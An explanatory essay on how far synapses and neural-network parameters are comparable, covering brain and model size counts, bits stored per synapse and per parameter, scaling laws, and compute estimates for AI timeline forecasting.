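# Synapses and neural-network parameters: how far they are equivalent, and what this means for AI timelines

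## What a synapse and a parameter are, and what it would mean for them to be equivalent

Synapses are the junctions through which nerve cells pass signals to one another. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside an artificial neural network, the kind of program behind today's language models. A brain learns largely by changing its synapses, and a network learns by changing its parameters, so forecasters trying to predict when AI will match human abilities have often compared the number of synapses in the brain with the number of parameters in a model. The human brain has between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion synapses, while the largest AI models of 2026 probably have several trillion parameters. These models are still far smaller than a brain if one parameter does the work of one synapse, but some may already be as large if a parameter does the work of a hundred.

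### Nerve cells and synapses

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal along a single fibre, the axon, which also branches and may reach thousands of other cells. The signal is a spike, a pulse of voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second and is nearly the same size every time. The timing and frequency of spikes vary. AI Impacts, a group that collects evidence for AI forecasts, estimates that neurons in the human brain average about 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which is very slow compared with computer parts.

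At most synapses a narrow gap separates the end of the axon from the next cell, and the signal crosses it as a chemical, called a neurotransmitter. The arriving spike lets calcium into the tip of the axon, which makes tiny packets of neurotransmitter empty into the gap. The neurotransmitter drifts across and attaches to receptor molecules on the far side, which open and let charged atoms through. At an excitatory synapse this pushes the receiving cell's voltage up, towards the threshold at which that cell spikes. An inhibitory synapse holds the voltage down. Each push is small, and a cell usually needs many of them close together in time before it spikes. Release is also partly random, and at many synapses a spike often releases no neurotransmitter.

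The strength of a synapse is the size of the effect that a spike in the sending cell has on the receiving cell. It depends on how readily the sending cell releases neurotransmitter and how many receptors the receiving cell has at the synapse, and experience changes both. In the best-studied case, the sending cell spikes just before the receiving cell. Calcium then flows into the receiving side and triggers reactions that add receptors and enlarge the synapse, so later spikes have a larger effect. Other patterns of timing weaken the synapse. These changes can last from minutes to years. The brain also grows new synapses and removes old ones.

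### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and compares the sum with a threshold. The weights and the threshold are its parameters. Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.5, −0.8 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.7. The sum is 0.9, which is above 0.7, so the neuron outputs 1.

Suppose a nerve cell has three synapses, two excitatory and one inhibitory, and spikes arrive only at the excitatory ones. Their effects on the cell's voltage add up, the voltage crosses the threshold, and the cell fires. Each weight in the arithmetic corresponds to the strength of a synapse. Modern networks use a smoother curve instead of a hard threshold, and they arrange the units in layers so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. But most of their parameters are still weights of this sort.

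Training sets the network's parameters by repeating a cycle called gradient descent. The network gives an answer, and the training program measures the error. The program then works backwards through the layers, using a method called backpropagation, to find out whether slightly increasing each parameter would have raised or lowered the error. It moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If the neuron above should not have fired, a training step would lower the weights 0.5 and 0.4, raise the threshold, and leave the −0.8 unchanged, because its input was 0 and so it didn't contribute to the error. A language model repeats this process over trillions of tokens (pieces of text somewhat shorter than a word on average), each time trying to predict the next one. After training, its parameters usually stay fixed, whereas a brain keeps adjusting its synapses for life.

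The similarity between a synapse and a parameter is therefore real but limited. The mathematician David Mumford describes the idea behind artificial networks as "an extremely simplified model of what animal neurons do". In *More than MACs*, a review of brain-inspired computing, Olin-Ammentorp (2025) calls it "undoubtedly reductive" to compare the timed, random release of a chemical with the multiplication of two numbers, but makes the comparison because AI systems are built on multiplication. A weight can also pass from positive to negative during training, while a synapse normally stays excitatory or inhibitory. Backpropagation gives each weight a correction calculated from the error of the whole network, whereas a synapse can change only in response to the signals that reach it.

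### How many of each

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a 2009 study by Frederico Azevedo and colleagues. *Hostages* (Mordecki, 2026), an essay on mathematics after AI, cites the study in its own comparison of brains and models. Azevedo's group broke down the tissue of four adult brains in detergent, which destroys the cells but leaves their nuclei evenly suspended in liquid. They stained the nuclei to distinguish neurons from other cells, counted the neurons' nuclei in small samples and scaled up the counts. About 69 billion neurons were in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and about 16 billion were in the cerebral cortex, which does most of what people would call thinking.

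Synapses have no nuclei to count, so researchers count the synapses in a tiny volume of thinly sliced tissue under a microscope and multiply up to the volume of the whole region. Estimates vary widely because this multiplication magnifies any error in the sample, and because synapses are denser in some places than in others. AI Impacts gives 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the whole brain, while Olin-Ammentorp and Mordecki both give 10^14 to 10^15. The wider range works out to an average of about 1,200 to 12,000 synapses per neuron, but the number varies greatly by cell type. The most common cell in the cerebellum receives only about four inputs, while a typical cell in the cortex receives thousands. As a result, the cerebellum contains most of the brain's neurons but only a minority of its synapses, which is a good reason to compare models with the brain by synapse count rather than neuron count.

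Parameters should be easier to count, since a computer file holds them all. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion. OpenAI did not disclose the size of its successor, GPT-4, which outsiders commonly put at 1.8 trillion. Sizes then fell for a while. *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, by the research nonprofit Epoch AI, estimated that the original GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had about 400 billion, and predicted that the shrinking would not last.

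Firm parameter counts for 2026 come from companies that publish their models' weights. The largest such model in July was Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 was slightly smaller, according to Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The French company Mistral later previewed Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*), and published its weights in late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

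A model can also have two parameter counts. Mistral's Large 4 has a trillion parameters, but only 49 billion are active, meaning they are used to process a given token. Large 4 and Kimi K3 are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and pass each token through only a few of them. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, so its two counts are the same. Which count to compare with the number of synapses depends on the purpose of the comparison. For stored knowledge, it is the total. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 41 mixture-of-experts models on obscure facts and found that total size explained about two thirds of the variation in their scores, while active size explained about two fifths.

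The parameter counts of the strongest closed models can only be guessed, and Li's guesses are the most elaborate. Li put about 1,300 factual questions to 93 open models of known size and found that each tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to the score. Li then used this relation to estimate the size of closed models from their scores, but the estimates depend heavily on how the answers are scored. The first version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Two researchers who sign as Benjamin and Lawrence reran the code for their forum post *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*. They found that it rounded negative scores up to zero, which made small models look better than they were, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not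 trust either. Li replied that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models".

The revised paper gives 4.7 trillion, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Some of its estimates are still odd. It puts Claude Opus 4.8 at about a quarter of the size of the older Opus 4.5, which Li attributes to the newer model declining to answer more often. Li's method does better against one outside check. Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes the Grok models, told investors that Grok 5 would have twice the parameters of Grok 3 and Grok 4, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. That implies 3 trillion for each of the older two. Li's method gives about 2 trillion, which is within its stated error.

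Two other figures are looser. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in his essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), assumes that frontier models have "roughly" 5 trillion parameters. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布* (2026), reported a rumour that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had 10 trillion, a few weeks before the model's release.

| Model | Parameters | Kind of figure | Synapses per parameter, at 10^14 synapses |
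|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | disclosed | 570 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | disclosed (Franzen) | 100 |
| Qwen3.8 | 2.4 trillion | disclosed (Xinhua) | 42 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | disclosed (Xinhua) | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion (1.1 to 11.2) | estimate (Li) | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (1.5 to 15.1) | estimate (Li) | 21 |
| Frontier models generally | 5 trillion | guess (Patel) | 20 |
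| Grok 5 | 6 trillion | Musk's announcement, during training (IBTimes UK) | 17 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 trillion | rumour (凤凰网) | 10 |

With 10^15 synapses, every number in the last column would be ten times larger. Mordecki's figure of 10^11 to 10^12 parameters for the largest networks is out of date, since Kimi K3 has more than 10^12.

### The question as forecasters met it

*Parameter vs Synapse?* is a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI and its risks. The poster wrote that, for AI timelines, the computational equivalence of a synapse and a parameter was "the biggest question I haven't seen addressed". The post was online by March 2021 but probably dates from before GPT-3, since the poster says the largest trainable models have "at most 10 billion parameters".

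The poster noted that the ratio bears on forecasts only if human-level AI comes from scaling up the learning methods now in use. Someone who expects engineers to write efficient programs by hand, as the roboticist Hans Moravec did when he compared the retina with edge-detection software, does not need the ratio.

The poster thought the answer could go either way. Some people think the brain has a better learning method than backpropagation, in which case a synapse should be worth more than a parameter. Others think the brain runs a "Rube Goldberg approximation of backpropagation", which gets a similar result with more parts and less success. In that case, a parameter should be worth more. The poster also gave a little weight to the fact that artificial networks that communicate in spikes, as nerve cells do, performed much worse than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that a parameter is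 worth more, because engineers have spent far more effort on ordinary networks and the chips that run them.

One person replied that whatever happens inside a synapse can affect the rest of the brain only by changing when the next cell fires. They argued that a digital copy could therefore leave out everything except that effect, and that one bit of precision might be enough. Another person asked what stood in the way of networks with a trillion parameters, which have since been built.

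### The ratio r and its four meanings

Let r be the number of parameters it takes to do the work of one synapse. If the two are strictly equivalent, r = 1. The value is lower if a parameter does more than a synapse and higher if it does less. A network that matched a brain with 10^14 synapses would need r × 10^14 parameters, which is a hundred trillion if r = 1 and one trillion, the size of Mistral Large 4, if r = 0.01.

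The difficulty is in defining "the work of one synapse". In the forum post, its meaning shifts from what a retina can do, to how often a network updates, to how well brains learn, and each meaning gives a different definition of r.

For storage, r is the number of bits a synapse holds divided by the number a parameter holds. For operations, r is the number of times per second a synapse acts on a signal divided by the number of times per second a parameter does. Both are ratios of physical quantities, which one can try to measure one part at a time.

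Comparing synapses and parameters by function requires looking at whole systems. One takes a piece of brain and a network that do the same job equally well, and divides the number of parameters in the network by the number of synapses in the piece of brain. It doesn't matter how either acquired its ability.

Forecasters most want to know about equivalence in learning, which is also the hardest kind to measure. Here r is the number of parameters per synapse that a network needs to reach the brain's level of skill through training. That number depends on how much data the network is trained on, so a value of r means little unless the amount of data is given with it.

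These can be far apart. Olin-Ammentorp uses an estimate of 4.7 bits per synapse, and Li cites experiments in which language models stored about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter. The two were measured in quite different ways, but taken at face value they make r for storage between 1.2 and 2.4. For operations, Olin-Ammentorp uses an average of 0.7 spikes per second, so a synapse acts about 0.7 times a second. In a dense model that writes, say, 50 tokens per second, each parameter acts 50 times a second, which makes r about 0.014. The same brain of 10^14 synapses thus corresponds to a model of more than 100 trillion parameters by storage and to one of about 1.4 trillion by operations. The second figure also depends on the computer, since a chip that ran the model twice as fast would halve it.

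### Scaling laws and training compute

Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that predict a model's error from its size and its data. The best known comes from the 2022 Chinchilla study by Google's laboratory DeepMind. It has the form L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E is a floor that no model can get below. The study's fit gave α as about 0.34 and β as about 0.28. More parameters shrink only the middle term and more data shrink only the last, so a surplus of one can make up for only a limited shortage of the other. Patel calculates that if a model with the best balance of size and data for its training compute were given infinitely many parameters, it would still need about a tenth of the data to reach the same error. (At the best balance the parameter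 term is about 0.8 times the data term. Infinitely many parameters would remove the parameter term, so the data term could grow 1.8-fold, which with β at 0.28 means roughly an eighth or a ninth of the data.) Patel estimates that a person meets some 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while a frontier model trains on tens to hundreds of trillions. On this formula, no number of synapses could close such a gap. The essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, on Gwern Branwen's website, lists the gap among puzzles for which many people have offered answers, "none satisfactory".

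Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. For a dense language model it is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token requires one multiplication and one addition per parameter in the forward pass, and about twice that in the backward pass, when the program works out the corrections. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the active parameters count. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10^23 operations. In December 2026, Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, put GPT-6 Astra at about 9.4 × 10^26, some 3,000 times as many. That was its highest estimate for any model, though about half of the notable models in the database have no figure. The Chinchilla study also found that the best use of a fixed amount of compute is to train on about 20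 tokens per parameter. Data should then grow in proportion to model size, and compute in proportion to its square. If r turns out ten times larger, a brain-sized model would therefore take a hundred times as much compute to train, and its likely date would be correspondingly later.

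## How much information a synapse stores and how much a parameter stores

Of the meanings of r, storage is the closest to something that can be measured directly. It is measured in bits, and one bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. A component with 26 equally likely states holds log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. The information stored in a synapse or a parameter must still be estimated. Nobody knows in advance how many states of a synapse the brain can tell apart. A computer file stores each parameter in a known number of bits, often 16 or 8, but the model's knowledge fills only part of them.

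### Measuring a synapse by its size

The figure of 4.7 bits per synapse is based on a few pairs of synapses in rats. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used electron-microscope images of thin slices to trace every synapse in a 6 × 6 × 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, a brain region that helps to form new memories. Most of these synapses sat on spines, which are small knobs on a dendrite, and the spine heads varied about 60-fold in volume.

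Occasionally one axon forms two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and are on the same receiving cell, so if experience determines a synapse's strength, the two should be equally strong. Any difference between them shows how imprecisely strength is set. The block contained ten such pairs, and tissue from two other rats contained seven more. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a median coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) of 0.083. For synapses from one axon onto different dendrites it was 0.39, and these were no closer in size than synapses picked at random.

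Bartol and colleagues calculated how many settings with this much spread fit into a 60-fold range. They treated each setting as a bell curve and spaced the curves so that an observer could tell neighbouring settings apart 69% of the time. At that spacing, each setting is about 17% larger than the one below it, so about 26 settings fit into the range (log 60 / log 1.17), which gives the 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 settings and 4.5 bits.

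The number of settings depends heavily on the method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues reanalysed the same block in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory* (2024). They sorted the spine heads from smallest to largest and started a new bin whenever the next head would make the sizes in a bin differ by more than those of a typical pair. They found 24 sizes, with a standard error of 5.4. Spread evenly, 24 sizes would carry 4.59 bits, but the actual, uneven spread carries 4.1. When they added one very large spine from another study, their count rose from 24 to 25, while the 2015 method's count rose from 26 to 39. Even 39 settings would carry only 5.3 bits, because each extra bit requires doubling the number of settings.

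Other synapses may hold less. Cailey Bromer and colleagues applied the 2015 method to the dentate gyrus, another part of the rat hippocampus, and in 2018 reported 2.7 bits per synapse. That rose to 3.7 bits half an hour after electrical stimulation that strengthens synapses. *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity* describes the same effect with the newer method. Multiplying 4.7 bits by the number of synapses in a human brain therefore assumes that human synapses everywhere are as precise as those in one small part of the rat brain.

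All these studies measured size and inferred strength from it. The inference is reasonable, because synapses with larger spine heads also have larger contact areas, more receptors and more packets of neurotransmitter ready for release. But other researchers recorded how reliably several synapses between the same two cells released neurotransmitter, and found about ten times as much variation as Bartol and colleagues found in spine volume. Because release is unreliable, it is also hard to infer a synapse's precise size from a single spike. If a synapse releases neurotransmitter on one spike in ten, averaging the noise down to the 8% variation found within pairs takes about 1,300 spikes, or 22 minutes at one spike per second.

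### Measuring a model by what it recalls

The best-known figure for language models is 2 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, got it by training models on facts whose information content they knew exactly. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, all drawn at random from lists of known length. A birth date chosen from 67,200 possibilities contains 16 bits and an employer chosen from 263 contains 8. A whole biography contains about 48 bits, plus a few for the name. They wrote the facts out in varied English sentences, trained models from scratch on those sentences, and used each model's remaining errors to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored.

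The result was close to 2 bits per parameter for models of many sizes and shapes, but only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. With 100 exposures per fact, it fell to 1 bit. Junk text reduced storage even more. At 100 exposures, models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge when seven eighths of the training text was junk. Web text contains a lot of junk and many rare facts, so a real language model probably stores less than 2 bits of fact per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that at 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

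In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random strings of tokens. These strings contain no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. The number of bits memorized is the length of the strings in bits minus their length after compression with the trained model. As the researchers added strings, this number rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter on average, and between 2.9 and 4.2 for individual small models. The figure may be higher than 2 because continuing a random string is simpler than attaching a fact to a name across many different wordings.

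Newer measurements vary with the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the same method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model, and reported at least 2 bits per parameter for one of them. The rate does not seem to improve as AI advances. Li compared 100 open models by release date and found that newer ones knew no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size, although they reasoned far better. A model can store a method of reasoning more compactly, but it still needs about 9 bits to store the year a minor journal began.

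Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) that such figures are too low because other researchers stopped training too soon. They trained tiny models on random facts of the form (Paris, capital of, France), for up to 40,000 exposures, until the models got every fact right. The number of facts a model could store grew exponentially with its width, which is the length of the list of numbers it uses to represent each word. But their parameter count leaves out the table that holds these lists, and the table grew with the number of facts. If N facts need about N lists, each of a length proportional to log N, the table has about N log N parameters. N facts about a similar number of things also carry about N log N bits, so the whole model would still store a roughly constant number of bits per parameter.

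### What lower precision costs

Engineers often quantize a model, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. Precision above 8 bits adds very little to what a parameter can store. Morris and colleagues found that models stored 3.83 bits per parameter with 32-bit weights and 3.51 with 16-bit weights. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded finished models to 8 bits without any loss of knowledge, but rounding to 4 bits left only 0.7 bits per parameter. *Bits and Memories* (2026) describes a model with 410 million parameters that, at 4 bits, lost a little under half its general capability and nearly three quarters of the passages it could previously repeat word for word.

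A model does better if it trains at low precision from the start, because it can adjust to the rounding. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, trained models on invented biographies at several precisions. In the smallest model, 4-bit weights stored 89% as much knowledge as 16-bit weights, and ternary weights, which can take only three values, stored 36% as much. Larger models stored a smaller share, and the largest ternary model stored only 6%. But the larger ternary models had first learned the facts and then lost them as the training steps got smaller. A different schedule of step sizes raised the largest one's share to about a quarter, so unstable training explains part of the loss but not most of it.

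*What the Loss Curve Misses* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) compared training with 4-bit and 16-bit arithmetic. The models' errors in predicting text differed by at most 2%, but the 4-bit models needed 1.3 to 1.5 times as many exposures to learn the same rare facts. So a precision somewhere between 4 and 8 bits can hold nearly everything a parameter learns, and a synapse's 4 to 5 bits are not much coarser than that.

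### Precision and usable memory

At 4.7 bits each, 10^14 synapses hold 4.7 × 10^14 bits, or about 59 terabytes. Olin-Ammentorp gives a range of 59 to 590 terabytes, since the brain may have 10^15 synapses. A model with 5 trillion parameters holds about 2.3 terabytes at 3.6 bits each, or 1.3 terabytes at 2 bits. By these estimates, the brain can store at least 26 times as much as the model.

These totals measure different things. The figure for synapses is a count of distinguishable states, and its counterpart in a model is the 8 or 16 bits used to store each parameter. The figure for parameters is the amount of information researchers recovered from models after training. Nobody has measured how many bits per synapse can be recovered from a brain, but physicists have calculated how far storage capacity and recoverable information can differ in simple networks.

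An artificial neuron with many inputs can store at most 2 bits per weight, even if its weights have unlimited precision. This follows from a result Elizabeth Gardner published in 1988. She studied a neuron with N inputs that must answer yes or no to each of P random input patterns, where the right answers are also random. When N is large, weights that produce all the right answers almost always exist if P is below 2N, and almost never if P is above it. Each answer is one bit, so the limit is 2N bits for N weights. An earlier count by Thomas Cover helps explain why the limit is 2N. There are 2^P ways to answer P patterns with yes or no, and a neuron with a threshold at zero can produce exactly half of them when P = 2N. Finer precision doesn't help much because most small changes to a weight leave every answer unchanged.

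Low-precision weights reduce capacity surprisingly little. The review *Neural networks* (2023) gives a limit of about 0.83 patterns per connection for weights with only two possible values, so infinite precision raises capacity only 2.4-fold. The way a network learns can matter more than the precision of its weights. In a Hopfield network, an early model of memory that links cells which are active together, N cells can store about 0.14N patterns. Each pattern has N bits and the network has about N² connections, so it stores about 0.14 bits per connection. *Memory Capacity of Networks with Stochastic Binary Synapses* (Dubreuil, Amit and Brunel, 2014) calculates the capacity of similar networks with two-state synapses, in patterns and in bits per synapse, and compares patterns shown to the network once with patterns shown many times.

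Gardner's approach still works for storing facts. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) gives a limit of p log p = d²/2 for a square grid of d² weights that links each of p items to another. Picking one item out of p takes log₂ p bits, so the grid holds about 0.7 bits per weight if the logarithm is natural. Some proofs show that a language model could store N facts in only about √N parameters. But a million random yes-or-no answers contain a million bits, so storing them in a thousand parameters would require a thousand binary digits per parameter, all of them correct, and no known training method can set weights that finely.

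In 2004, Nicolas Brunel and colleagues applied the same theory to a real cell, the Purkinje cell in the cerebellum. It receives about 150,000 synapses from one kind of fibre, and they estimated that it could learn up to 40,000 associations, or 5 kilobytes. That is about 0.27 bits per synapse, far below the 4.7 bits estimated by counting synapse sizes. If synapses elsewhere are similar, the usable memory of 10^14 synapses is about 3.4 terabytes, which is close to what the largest models hold.

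### What raises the figure for the brain

Both the strength of a synapse and the choice of cells it connects store information. In most models, every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, so the pattern of connections stores no such information. One forum commenter estimated the information in a synapse's choice of target at 34 bits, because specifying one target among 2 × 10^10 neurons takes log₂(2 × 10^10) ≈ 34 bits. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* also derives the limit on this information as the logarithm of the number of cells where a new synapse could grow, but adds that a brain has to retrieve the information through spikes.

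Thirty-four bits is far too many, because an axon can form a synapse only with a dendrite that it passes closely. Armen Stepanyants and colleagues estimated in 2002 that very roughly a tenth to a third of the places where an axon passes close to a dendrite have a synapse. Recording which places have one takes about 3 to 5 bits per synapse. Wiring could therefore double the raw figure, though some of the wiring comes from genes and early development rather than from learning.

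A synapse may also have internal states that don't affect its present strength. Memory theorists introduced these states because new memories overwrite old ones if strengths have upper and lower limits. In the simplest models with such limits, the number of memories that a fast-learning network can retain grows only with the logarithm of its number of synapses. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a synapse that works like a row of connected beakers, in which the level of liquid in the first beaker is the strength. Liquid flows slowly between the first beaker and larger ones, so traces of old experiences remain in the larger beakers while new experiences change the level in the first. A network of these synapses can store a number of memories nearly proportional to its number of synapses.

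Measuring only spine volume would miss the levels in the other beakers, so the raw figure could be several times too low. But these levels mainly keep memories from fading and do not let each synapse take part in many more of them. Nobody has yet measured them in a real synapse, and they may not be necessary. In *Optimal Learning Rules for Discrete Synapses*, Barrett and van Rossum (2008) calculated that synapses with a few fixed states store about as much as synapses that can vary without limit, provided the number of synapses per neuron stays within a limit similar to the numbers in real brains.

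### What lowers it

The synapse pairs that gave the figure of 4.7 bits are also a reason to lower the total, because two synapses of the same size between the same two cells hold the same information twice. Such pairs were rare in the hippocampus, but Bartol and colleagues mention cells in the cortex that have 4 to 8 connections between them. If these synapses also match in size, there are 4 to 8 times fewer independent strengths than synapses between those cells. Synapses can also share information in less obvious ways. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026) offers a theory for calculating the information that connections store in pairs and larger groups, which one would need to correct for the overlap.

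Silent synapses lack the receptors needed to respond under normal conditions. In 2022, Dimitra Vardalaki and colleagues reported that thin protrusions with silent synapses made up about 30% of all protrusions on dendrites in the visual cortex of adult mice. Silent synapses lower the total only modestly, and a synapse that learning has silenced still holds information, much like a weight of zero. The turnover of synapses is a bigger problem for long-term memory. In 2015, Alessio Attardo and colleagues estimated that spines in the hippocampus of living mice last one to two weeks on average, in the same area where Bartol's group had measured spines in rats. But many spines in the cortex last for months or longer.

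The largest proposed reduction comes from a forum debate about how much memory human-level AI would need. One participant thought that counting synapses overstates the brain's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000, because synapses calculate as well as store. A chip can fetch one stored number and use it in a thousand calculations, but a brain may have to keep a separate copy of the same knowledge in each place that uses it. The participant called this only the most plausible theory so far, and the size of the factor is a guess. However, the brain does need copies wherever it does the same thing in many places at once, as in the early stages of vision.

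### Memory inside the cell

The psychologist Randy Gallistel thinks that the brain doesn't store its memories in synapses. Animals remember quantities, such as how long a delay lasted or how far away the nest is, and later calculate with them. Gallistel argues that a synapse's strength can't store such a number in a form the brain could read back, because many experiences change the strength and only their combined effect remains. He thinks cells could store numbers better in molecules, much as they store genes in DNA. A strand of a thousand DNA letters can hold 2,000 bits, so if he is right, we can infer almost nothing about the brain's storage capacity from the number of synapses.

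Gallistel's favourite evidence comes from experiments by Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues on Purkinje cells in ferrets. They repeatedly paired stimulation of the fibres leading to a cell with a second signal after a fixed delay. The cell learned to pause its firing at about the time the second signal was due. Changes in synaptic strength could explain the size of the pause, but they do not easily explain its timing, because the stimulation was the same throughout the delay. The researchers concluded in 2014 that the cell itself stores the interval.

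Researchers who think synapses store memories cite experiments that changed memories by changing synapses. Sadegh Nabavi and colleagues taught rats to fear the stimulation of a brain pathway, then removed the fear by weakening the pathway's synapses and restored it by strengthening them. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues shrank the spines that had grown while mice practised balancing on a turning rod, and the mice lost the skill. These results make it very likely that synapses hold much of what animals learn. They do not rule out further storage inside cells. The Purkinje experiments are good evidence that cells store some information internally, but what they store is an interval of a fraction of a second, which takes only a few bits. Nobody has found a molecule that neurons use to write and read numbers on the scale Gallistel has in mind.

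### How much a person remembers

Estimates of what people remember are far below any of these capacities. In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer used experiments in which people read texts or looked at pictures and later took memory tests. He calculated that, to score as well as they did, they must have kept about 2 bits per second, and this rate was similar for very different kinds of material. Over a lifetime, allowing for forgetting, this came to around 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes.

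Zheng and Meister reached a figure of similar size by studying behaviour. According to Olin-Ammentorp, they found that people take in or act on about 10 bits per second in tasks as different as speaking, playing video games and solving a Rubik's cube. A person who stored all of that for 16 hours a day over 70 years would accumulate about 1.5 × 10^10 bits, or 1.8 gigabytes.

| Basis of the estimate | Bits per synapse | Total for 10^14 synapses | Parameters needed at 2 bits each |
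|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable sizes plus choice of partner | 8 to 10 | 100 to 125 TB | 400 to 500 trillion |
| Distinguishable sizes (Bartol and colleagues) | 4.7 | 59 TB | 235 trillion |
| Gardner's limit for a single neuron | 2 | 25 TB | 100 trillion |
| Brunel's estimate for a Purkinje cell | 0.27 | 3.4 TB | 13 trillion |
| Hopfield network | 0.14 | 1.8 TB | 7 trillion |
| 10 bits per second for 70 years | 0.00015 | 1.8 GB | 7 billion |
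| Landauer's estimate | 0.00001 | 125 MB | 0.5 billion |

The last two rows are probably too low as estimates of everything a brain learns. Landauer tested memory for words and pictures, and Zheng and Meister measured the information people use, not the roughly 10^9 bits per second that their senses deliver. Learning to see, walk or recognize a voice may store a lot of information in synapses that no memory test would detect. But the estimates are reasonable for facts, and they help answer a question from Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur who writes about AI. He asked in August 2025 how language models can remember so many more facts than people do when the brain has about 55 times as many connections as GPT-4. Three chatbots gave rough estimates of a few million facts for an adult and a few billion for a leading model, though Newman warned that their reasoning was very loose.

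The main reason is that people never encounter that many facts. At 50 bits each, three million facts take up 1.5 × 10^8 bits, well within Landauer's estimate and less than a millionth of the brain's raw capacity. A model is trained on at least a hundred thousand times as much text as a person reads, and three billion facts would still fill only about 4% of a model the size of GPT-4. Time limits how many facts a person learns, and having ten times as many synapses would not raise that number.

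It is unclear what the brain does with so much capacity. Newman suggested that models learn in a shallower way, which makes their knowledge more compact but harder to apply to new situations. Someone replied that many synapses may be close to random, because the brain has no method like backpropagation for training them all. Newman saw no reason to think so, and pointed out that the brain also learns by forming some synapses and removing others. Another possibility is that learning quickly takes more storage. A model needs to see a fact about 1,000 times to store 2 bits per parameter, while a person can often remember a fact after hearing it once. Networks that learn from a single exposure store much less per connection, so spare synapses might help people learn from so little data. If so, a model that learned as quickly as a person might need far more parameters than it would take just to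 store what the person knows.

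## How many operations a synapse performs and how often a parameter is used

Two synapses can store the same amount of information but do very different amounts of work, because one may receive hundreds of spikes in the time the other receives one. Likewise, some parameters are used for every token a model writes, and others for only one token in fifty. Forecasters measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Synapses do not perform FLOP, so forecasters estimate how many a computer would need to imitate what a synapse does.

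*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) gives the most thorough answer. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote it for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. He assumes, as did one person who replied to *Parameter vs Synapse?*, that a program has to reproduce only the signals between nerve cells and can leave out most of the chemistry inside them. The main signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so he estimates how many arrive each second and how many FLOP it takes to reproduce each one.

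### Counting spikes

Carlsmith assumes that the brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and that each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, which gives a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.

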